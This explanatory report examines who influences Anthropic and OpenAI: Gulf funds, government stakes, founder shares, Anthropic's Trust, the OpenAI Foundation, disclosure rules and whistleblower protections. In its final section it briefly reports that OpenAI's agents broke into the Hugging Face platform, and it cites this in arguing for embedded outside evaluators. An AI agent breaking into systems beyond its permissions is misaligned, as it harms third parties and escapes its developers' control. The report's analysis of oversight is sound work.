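Anthropic then took money from two Gulf funds. Qatar's state fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, joined a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Anthropic's announcements mention no board seat or veto for either fund, but companies rarely publish the side letters that might grant such rights. Since the listing, neither fund has been able to elect a director against the founders' wishes. Anthropic also has ample cash, so the prospect of more money from a fund should now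 matter much less.

MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic by planning a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. If OpenAI comes to rely on that site, the UAE will have leverage as a supplier as well as an investor.

Gulf investors may also influence AI policy through the US government. In May 2025, a company part-owned by the Trump family announced that MGX would use the company's cryptocurrency for a $2 billion investment. About two weeks later, the US agreed to let the UAE buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. The New York Times investigated both deals and reported no evidence that either side had explicitly traded one deal for the other.

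### Shares in Intel and a cut of Nvidia's sales

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, money it had already awarded Intel in grants but not yet paid. The government has no board seat and must vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it formally has less power than an ordinary investor with the same stake.

The way the government got its Intel shares is more troubling. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. After the deal, Trump told reporters that Tan had come to see him wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the country $10 billion. Tan may have had good commercial reasons to agree, but by Trump's own account the threat to his job was part of the bargain.

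Officials are supposed to refuse an export licence if a sale would endanger national security, but the government takes a cut of Nvidia's chip sales to China, so it loses revenue whenever they block one.

Both arrangements could spread to AI developers. A government that lends a developer money for data centres could ask for shares, and one that controls exports of powerful models could ask for part of the revenue. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June 2026 to argue against an export control, according to Fortune.

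OpenAI proposed a gentler form of public ownership in April 2026, in a policy paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. A public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens. The paper left open who would put money into the fund. The fund would spread the gains from AI more widely, but it would also give voters and officials a financial reason to oppose strict regulation of the companies it invested in.

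### Persuasion and coercion

American officials may criticise a company, urge it to change and refuse to buy its products, but they may not threaten it with official punishment to suppress speech they dislike. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easier on unrelated violations by Lloyd's of London if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment.

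Judges ask whether a reasonable listener would have taken an official's words, in context, as a threat. They consider the official's tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. An official who tells a bank that an AI company is reckless is persuading it, but if she adds that the bank's next inspection will go better without that customer, she is probably coercing it.

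Hegseth's boycott resembled Vullo's alleged offer because both pressured other businesses to drop an organisation that officials disliked. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's argument that a dispute over contract terms can't involve protected speech. But the ruling protects only speech. It would have been little help to Intel, because a demand for shares doesn't punish anyone for expressing an opinion.

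Companies rarely sue over such pressure, partly because a company that wins in court this year may need a licence from the same officials next year. Most threats are also private, and their effect is hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a case over officials pressing social media companies to remove posts, because the plaintiffs couldn't adequately link the companies' decisions about their posts to that pressure. Winning may not bring compensation. After the *Vullo* ruling, a lower court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages.

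Companies can also profit from giving in to the government. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Nvidia might have had a good case against the government's 25% share of its revenue from sales to China. But it had little reason to sue, because 75% of that revenue was better than none. When Trump issued or threatened orders against large law firms in 2025, four sued and won in the lower courts, while nine others made deals with him. If so many law firms preferred to settle, other companies probably will too.

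Anthropic had unusually good evidence for a lawsuit because Hegseth made his threat in front of several of its representatives, and he and Trump then explained the punishment on social media.

### Who should set the limits

Governments have a strong democratic claim to decide how their armed forces use AI, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If a few companies supply the most capable models, their contract terms could in effect become national policy on surveillance and weapons. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. AFPI's Joel Thayer argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

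However, "lawful" includes anything Congress hasn't yet considered, which matters a great deal for a technology this new. If a supplier refuses to sell for a dangerous purpose, the government can still find another supplier or ask Congress to settle the question. The department could have regained full control of its operations simply by replacing Claude.

Democratic accountability also requires officials to stay within the powers that legislators gave them and to explain their decisions to someone who can overrule them. Hegseth's boycott failed this test because it had no legal basis, yet it frightened customers for weeks before a judge could suspend it. Even Thayer agreed with Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking national security.

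The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens such review. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, objects that the ruling widens the definition of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less sure where they stand. If the ruling survives, a company that considers a military use unsafe will have more reason to accept that use quietly, and the public may never learn of the company's doubts.

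## Trusts, nonprofits and founder shares

When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms in February 2026, it put several billion dollars of revenue at risk. If shareholders who cared mainly about that money had been able to elect the board, they might have replaced the directors who allowed the refusal. To try to prevent this, Anthropic has a trust and a special share for its founders, and OpenAI has a nonprofit that appoints the company's board.

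To judge such a structure, it helps to ask who elects the directors, who can change the rules, who controls the information, and who funds the company. A company can do well on the first question and still fail on the others. For example, directors whom investors can't dismiss may know only what management tells them and may still need the investors' money.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

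Anthropic described its share classes in the filing for its listing. Only two of the five carry a claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
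| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic can sell any number of Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but those votes come out of the remaining 49.9%.

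The founders decide by majority how to vote their special share. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose shareholders propose that Anthropic publish more about its safety tests, and 70% of Class A votes are in favour. If four founders oppose the proposal, it gets 35% of the total and fails. If the founders are deadlocked, their votes also split 70 to 30, and the proposal passes.

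The special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at their company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders won't be able to replace all of their elected directors at a single meeting.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan who said the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from shareholder pressure. The founders own far less of the company than they control. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares and that 847 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo.

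### Who controls the Trust

The Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Zinner reports from that document that the trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Because no one outside the group, including investors, has a say in who becomes a trustee, a weak set of trustees could keep choosing weak successors.

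Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees can do this only indirectly, by replacing directors who refuse to stop something.

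The Trust has less power over one of its four seats, the "designated" seat. When the Trust fills it, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the change and put it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires a committee of independent directors, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board.

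The exception covers only one seat, but without that seat the Trust has three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. They may be able to deny it a majority, but the conclusion is too broad if it means that they can choose all the Trust's directors.

The rules for changing the Trust are harder to determine. Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on any charter amendment that would damage its special rights, so the Trust can block an amendment removing its power to elect directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter in force before the listing also required the Trust's consent before its share could become an ordinary one.

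The trust agreement is a separate document with its own rules. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, because the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. In early October 2026 the agreement was still unpublished, and loops urged Anthropic to release it along with a second secret contract, a voting agreement that might bind the Trust's choice of directors. The size of the supermajority matters a great deal, and so does whether the founders' new share counts towards it. If it does, the founders already have more than half the votes.

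### One decision under the rules

Suppose all seven seats on Anthropic's board are full, management wants to release a new model now, and the trustees think it should wait six months. The trustees have no vote on the release. If the board takes up the question, the four directors the Trust elected can outvote the other three and delay the model. But they don't have to follow the Trust's wishes, and if one of them sides with management, the release goes ahead by four votes to three.

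The trustees can try to replace her. If she holds one of the three ordinary Trust seats, they can remove her and elect someone who agrees with them, and the next vote goes four to three for waiting. If she holds the designated seat, the nominating committee can refuse to approve her removal, and employees then decide. If the employees keep her, the release stands. Either way, the model may be public before the trustees have finished.

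The founders' 50.1% doesn't affect this, because the general vote doesn't fill the Trust's seats. The founders can still influence the result, because two of them are directors, one sits on the nominating committee, and the employees who would settle a dispute work for them. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than an ordinary company's staff would, and could well side with the trustees. But most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against their board in 2023, when they also had a share sale at stake.

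With one Trust seat vacant, the Trust's directors can't outvote the others. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a three-to-three tie among the remaining six directors, so he would have decided a dispute between the Trust's directors and management.

### What the Trust has done since 2023

The vacancy arose when Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the Trust had elected in 2024, resigned from the board in May 2026. His seat was still empty in late October. The Trust had also chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's election in April 2026 gave the Trust's directors a majority for the first time, but they lost it within weeks when Kreps resigned.

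Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it gave the Trust this right on schedule. The trustees have been slower to use it, and the seat they left empty was the one that gave the Trust control. A five-month search for a director isn't unusual, and recruiting may have been hard while the company was preparing for a record stock-market listing.

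Only one of the first five trustees remains, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano left in 2024, when he joined the US AI Safety Institute. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's in October.

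Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety, and at least two run other organisations. This matters because, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that doesn't understand a choice does best to accept the executive's recommendation. Trustees are one step further from these choices than directors. They have some rights to information. Under the pre-listing charter, Anthropic had to tell the Trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. On most other matters, trustees presumably depend on what directors and executives tell them.

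There is a case for trustees who don't specialise in AI safety. Bernanke knows how an institution resists political pressure, and Stubbs has advised the government on national security as a member of JASON, a group of independent scientists. The trustees mainly choose directors, which takes judgement about people more than technical skill, and they can consult experts. But the directors they have chosen don't specialise in AI safety either, including Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee.

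The public record shows the Trust electing directors, choosing trustees and offering advice. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust, and the company's safety policy has required it to consult the Trust. Nobody has published evidence that the Trust has removed a director, delayed a model or changed a policy. The record so far is consistent with the trustees being satisfied with Anthropic's decisions, getting their way in private or being too passive.

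### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit has more formal power than Anthropic's Trust because it appoints the company's entire board. This power comes from a special class of shares and doesn't depend on the nonprofit's financial stake, which was about 26% when the restructuring closed, slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

But most members of the Foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors, are company directors themselves. At the time of the restructuring, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's. Altman was on both. Christiano's arrival in September 2026 brought the number of outsiders to two. If those two wanted to dismiss the company's board for neglecting safety, they would need votes from colleagues who would lose their own seats on it.

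One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors see the company's papers and hear from its executives, which Anthropic's trustees may not. A separate board would be more independent but would probably know less. It might be best for a few directors to sit on both boards and a majority to sit only on the Foundation's, with their own staff to check what the company tells them.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, is meant to be a more direct check. It reviews how the company tests and protects its models, and it can require changes or halt a release. This power is stronger than any Anthropic has given its trustees, because the committee can stop a release without first replacing a director. But the other three members were also directors of the company when the restructuring closed. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee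 could ask for a delay until the company had made a model safer. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

The Foundation also has a stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion at the restructuring's valuation. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 10% would have cost the Foundation $13 billion, about half of the $25 billion it had just promised to spend on health research and on protecting society from AI's risks. Its directors could sincerely believe that a faster release would do more good by paying for more research. Anthropic's Trust doesn't face this temptation because it has no financial stake in Anthropic.

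### The attorneys general's conditions

Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, could have sued to stop OpenAI's restructuring. They agreed not to object on conditions that included these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission.
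- The Safety and Security Committee stays part of the Foundation and keeps its power to halt a release.
- The committee's chair doesn't sit on the company's board, but attends its meetings and receives its information.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must be people who aren't on the company's board.

OpenAI also agreed to remain in California and to tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

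These conditions give OpenAI's structure an enforcer outside the company, which Anthropic's mostly lacks. An attorney general represents the public and can go to court if the Foundation neglects its mission. Anthropic's stockholders can sue over how its directors balance profit and mission, but they are poorly suited to protect everyone else's interests.

The conditions are also weak in places. Two outsiders on a board of this size can ask awkward questions but can't win a vote. The safety rule covers only the issues that directors classify as safety, so if they call an early release a matter of commercial timing, they can weigh stockholders' interests. A few state lawyers can't easily monitor this, and a later attorney general may not want to try. Not For Private Gain reported early signs of loose supervision, which add to the concern.

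### Whether the nonprofit lost control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and concentrate on charity. It dropped that plan in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. News reports and critics have repeatedly described the nonprofit as losing control of the company, in one case referring to the dropped plan.

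The Foundation's power depends on its class of shares, not on the size of its 26% stake, which other reports used to measure it. Measuring power that way would also make Amazon one of the most powerful voters at Anthropic. The disagreement over who can remove the company's directors is more serious, but it has little effect on how much power the Foundation holds. The states' condition reserves appointments to the Foundation and gives it a power of removal without clearly making that power exclusive. Even if other stockholders could remove a director, only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

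The nonprofit kept formal control of OpenAI but gave up other rights. Its board used to govern the business directly, but now must act mainly through the directors it appoints and the safety committee. It can no longer declare alone that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence. The caps on investors' profits are also gone. Any value above those caps would have belonged to the nonprofit, which now has a fixed stake and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

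### The argument from amoral drift

*Amoral Drift*, the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, predicts that structures like these will gradually give way. They protect a company from ordinary shareholders, but not from the superstakeholders who supply its chips, cloud computing, labour and capital and want it to grow.

The rest of the argument can be put in steps:

1. A company at the frontier of AI needs more resources every year, so it needs its superstakeholders more.
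2. They can withhold what they provide, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.
3. Directors who want the company to survive give way, or learn not to provoke a conflict.
4. Each concession makes the company bigger and more dependent, so the next conflict is harder to win.

No step requires anyone to break a rule or openly abandon the mission. Trustees could keep their right to elect directors throughout and never use it, because doing so never seemed worth the damage.

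Soon after Altman's return, Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita had reached a similar conclusion in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He argued that the profit motive would be hard to restrain even with creative governance, and that OpenAI's crisis had shown how little a nonprofit's legal control could achieve once employees and a major investor opposed it. He has since discussed Anthropic's listing with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*.

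Events since the chapter appeared only partly support its argument. OpenAI removed its profit caps, as the argument predicts. But it had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, and it gave up that plan while two attorneys general were examining it. The argument gives too little weight to outsiders who have legal power and don't need the company to succeed.

Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if safeguards fell short, and two days later it refused the Defense Department's terms. The argument needs a clearer test, because a supporter could call the first decision drift and the second an exception, and could explain almost any decision that way. One test would be whether Anthropic gives up commitments when a supplier or group of employees has the most leverage, rather than when its managers change their minds about safety.

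Another reply is that the main pressure comes from rivals. Even if the founders owned all of Anthropic's shares and data centres and had plenty of cash, they would still worry that a less careful company might get ahead, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise. If competition is the main cause, better trusts and nonprofits won't help much, and laws that apply to every company would do more. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company needs so much money and computing power largely to keep up with its rivals.

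The structures still have value despite both replies. Anthropic's trustees can't pay its computing bills, but they do make it impossible for a hostile investor to buy a majority of the board. Removing one source of pressure is useful as long as nobody assumes that the others are gone too.

### Founders instead of investors

Anthropic gave its founders their special share three years after it set up its Trust. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its shareholders to approve the change. Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing, according to KSL.

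The case for founder shares is reasonable. The founders chose the mission, understand the technology and can accept a bad quarter without fearing for their jobs. Trustees who meet occasionally can't match that commitment. A public company without such shares would also have to deal with investors who want a quick rise in the share price.

The refusal in February is the best example of founders putting a principle ahead of revenue, and it is good evidence that these founders will accept losses. But they refused nine months before they had any extra votes, so the refusal doesn't show that they needed 50.1% of the votes. They might need that majority now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares.

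The objection is that the special share moves power from investors to founders without making anyone more accountable. It would protect the founders just as well if they lost interest in safety or turned out to be wrong about it. Mark Zuckerberg has similar protection at Meta, and few people would call that a safety measure. Popular AI makes the same point about Anthropic's users, who can buy shares or pay for Claude and still have almost no say in its rules.

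Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued more generally against permanent founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They said that a founder's special knowledge tends to go out of date, and that founders who sell most of their shares keep control while bearing less of the cost of their mistakes. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their combined stake from roughly 10% to 2% but leave them with 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still help decide how the special share votes.

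A founder's small stake may be an advantage for a company with a public mission, because a founder who owns little has less to gain from a risky release. But someone who plans to give billions of dollars of shares to charity still has a good reason to want a high share price until they make the gift, and perhaps afterwards if the charity keeps the shares.

Investors in founder-controlled companies haven't done badly in the past. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class did slightly worse than comparable stocks. This may be because founders of the best companies can demand extra votes. Shareholder returns also don't measure harm to other people.

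Anthropic's founders face more limits than Zuckerberg. Four of the seven have to agree before they can use their votes, and the Trust elects most of the board. But the founders have some influence over the body that is supposed to check them, through the nominating committee and the employee vote. A cleaner design would keep founders off that committee, or give the final decision on the designated seat to people who don't work for them.

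Unlike the Trust's share, the founders' share will eventually expire. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. By then, several rounds of trustees may have chosen their successors, and those in charge may never have met any of today's trustees. They will also have had little practice at overruling anyone.

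## Disclosure rules, outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's trustees have been satisfied, persuasive in private or passive, because no rule requires anyone to publish what the trustees asked for. Most other influence on AI companies and their regulators is hidden for the same reason. Campaigners, legislators and researchers have proposed many ways to reveal it, and these proposals can be tested against the cases already known.

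### How the facts came to light

| What became public | How | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's approval rights over OpenAI's structure (2019) | Exhibits in Musk's lawsuit | Between six and seven years |
| Microsoft's objections to candidates for OpenAI's board (2023) | The same lawsuit | Two and a half years |
| A cloud company's right to advance notice of an AI partner's decisions | Compulsory orders from the FTC | At least a year, with the names blacked out |
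| Google's right to consult Anthropic's managers (2022) | A British merger inquiry | About two years |
| Capacity milestones on Amazon's 2026 investment in Anthropic | A stock-market filing | About six months, with the figures blacked out |
| OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism by former staff | Documents leaked to Vox | Years |
| Amodei's view that Gulf investors would gain "soft power" (2025) | A message leaked to WIRED | Days |
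| The OpenAI board's ignorance of ChatGPT's launch (2022) | An interview with Helen Toner | Eighteen months |
| Open Philanthropy's hope of influencing OpenAI (2017) | Its own website | Almost none |

Contract terms that suited both sides mostly stayed secret until a court, a regulator or a stock-market listing forced their disclosure. Some were disclosed too late to be of use. The public could read about Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's restructuring only after the restructuring was over.

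### Contracts, shareholdings and mergers

A company listed in the US must file its important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, though it can black out some sensitive terms. A private company such as OpenAI has no such duty. A broader rule would make every large AI developer, listed or not, file its agreements with major investors and suppliers.

Such a rule would have revealed Microsoft's approval rights in 2019, but it probably wouldn't have changed the 2025 bargain, because both companies already knew what the contract allowed. Publishing Anthropic's trust agreement, as loops proposed, could matter more, because investors and staff would learn, before anyone tries to change the Trust, how large a majority that requires.

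Disclosure rules for large shareholders are mostly based on votes. In the US, anyone with more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must report it. The rule doesn't cover non-voting shares, which are what Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. Their stakes are public because the prospectus listed them. The thresholds for listed companies are 3% of the votes in Britain and 5% in the EU. Britain also makes private companies name anyone who has more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who has "significant influence or control" by other means, a test that is closer to what matters at an AI company.

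American merger law has a similar gap. Companies must notify the government before large purchases of voting shares, but purchases of non-voting shares are generally exempt. In Britain, technology companies that the CMA has designated as especially powerful must report some minority investments once they reach 15% of the shares or votes. Google is one of these companies, but its 13.4% stake in Anthropic is just below the threshold.

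Earlier notice probably wouldn't have changed the CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI. The authority heard about the 2023 agreements within weeks, and in 2019 there were no British sales to give it grounds to act. Notice would be useful only if the law let the CMA return to an old investment once the start-up had grown.

### What directors could learn

Listed American companies must disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest. British directors must tell their fellow directors, but not the public, about any personal interest in a deal with the company. An AI developer could go further and keep a register of its directors' and executives' outside investments, open to the whole board and perhaps to the public.

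A register is probably the cheapest of the remedies for companies, and it suits what happened at OpenAI. With one, the directors would have known that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while they could still ask him to transfer it, and they would have known about his stake in Helion before anyone proposed a deal. That might have reduced the mistrust between them. It would not have addressed Toner's other complaints, which concerned what Altman told the board about safety.

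Directors need information that doesn't pass through the chief executive. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that developers should have a team that checks whether their safety procedures work and reports to the board. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, doesn't.

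An internal auditor at OpenAI in 2023 could have checked the claims in Sutskever's memo, such as those about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. Routine audits would also have attracted less attention than a dozen sudden interviews. With better evidence, the directors might have explained themselves to the staff or decided that Altman should stay, though it is hard to say which. The auditor would need protection too, because she may become cautious if the chief executive controls her budget and promotion.

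### Rules for officials

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying registers | Cover employees who spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying | Cover hired consultants who contact ministers or top officials, but not companies' own staff | Companies must register to meet commissioners and senior officials |
| Officials' meetings | No general duty to publish; White House visitor logs are optional | Departments publish ministers' meetings quarterly, often with a few words on the subject | Commissioners and Commission managers publish meetings with lobbyists, with minutes since 2025 |
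| Private interests | Waivers allow some conflicts; part-time advisers' forms are usually confidential | Ministers' relevant interests are public | Commissioners' declarations are public, and Parliament examines them before the vote |
| After leaving office | One or two years' limit on contacting former colleagues, for senior officials | Ministers may not lobby for two years | Commissioners must notify new jobs for two years, and the president for three |

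The British lobbying register excludes people who lobby for their own employer, so it would omit Sam Altman and nearly everyone else who lobbies for an AI company. The EU's register is much broader, but it covers only lobbying of EU institutions, which leaves out Mistral's efforts to get the French government to weaken the AI Act. American filings show how much a company spent on lobbying but not what it asked for.

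Members of the European Parliament who draft its position on a bill must list the organisations that gave them input. If American legislators had to publish the draft bills they receive, voters could have read Anthropic's draft before Politico did, and the criticism that led the company to promise a rewrite could have come sooner.

Visitor logs would have added little to what the public knew about the decision on Nvidia's exports, since the press had already reported when Jensen Huang met President Trump. Minutes of the meetings would be far more useful, but no president is likely to publish them before deciding.

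Stricter limits on ethics waivers could have changed more. A public disclosure form would have let anyone check what David Sacks still owned. A ban on industry-wide waivers would have forced him to sell his holdings in the industry, stay out of decisions about it or decline the job. The policy might have been the same, but nobody would have had to guess at his motives. Senator Warren has introduced a bill with tighter rules for part-time officials.

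Waiting periods would have been less effective in the cases covered here. Doug Gurr left Amazon in 2020, more than four years before he became the CMA's interim chair, so even a long waiting period wouldn't have kept him out. Rishi Sunak took his jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic under published conditions, including a ban on lobbying ministers for them, but the committee that set the conditions couldn't punish anyone who ignored them. The government abolished the committee in October 2025 and said that former ministers who seriously break the rules could lose their severance pay.

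### What whistleblower laws protect

An employee may know about pressure on a company long before a court or regulator does. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than the SEC or the auditors did. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

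California's SB 53 has protected some staff at AI developers since January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a company may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of the law's safety rules. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If she sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

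SB 53 defines its whistleblower protections narrowly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. "Covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear how many people that includes. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53.

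If the invented company Larkfield is large enough for the law to apply and its published safety framework promises twelve weeks of tests, any employee can report a cut to six weeks as a violation. If the framework gives no period, a safety employee who reports the cut needs reasonable cause to believe that it creates a catastrophic danger. Knowing that an investor asked for the cut doesn't help her in either case, because the law protects reports about danger and illegality, and most influence is neither dangerous nor illegal.

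SB 53 may help boards more than the public. Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on their reports, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't get to see it. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this in 2022, though probably no one would have used it to mention ChatGPT, because few people inside the company considered it catastrophic.

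The federal bill is broader. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover contractors and former staff, protect reports to members of Congress, and set no minimum number of victims. A whistleblower who wins a case would get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, the bill had not moved since its referral to another committee in May 2025.

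Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list several gaps. The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. It doesn't cover violations of state law, though most American AI rules are state laws. It doesn't mention equity, which OpenAI threatened to take from people who left. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to the press after other routes have failed.

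Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows why the last gap matters. Either law would have let an employee in his position warn an attorney general, whatever the departure agreement said, but he wanted to be free to warn the public. OpenAI dropped its terms because journalists published them, and neither law clearly protects the people who leak such documents.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It also covers contractors, shareholders and board members, and since August 2026 it has applied to violations of the AI Act. But a report must concern a breach of EU law, and it is uncertain how much the directive helps an engineer in San Francisco. Britain's 1998 law covers dangers to health or safety with no minimum number of victims and overrides gagging clauses, but it leaves out people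 who are genuinely self-employed.

Two recent disputes at OpenAI would test any of these laws. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Her concerns don't fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so to be protected she would probably have needed to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

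That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information and said they had followed the working norms of the time. Because they are parties to the dispute, their letter isn't enough to establish why OpenAI fired them, but they know better than most people what their colleagues told them afterwards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

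### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models couldn't have caught problems like this one, because they arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators would need to work inside the company with the same access as an employee.

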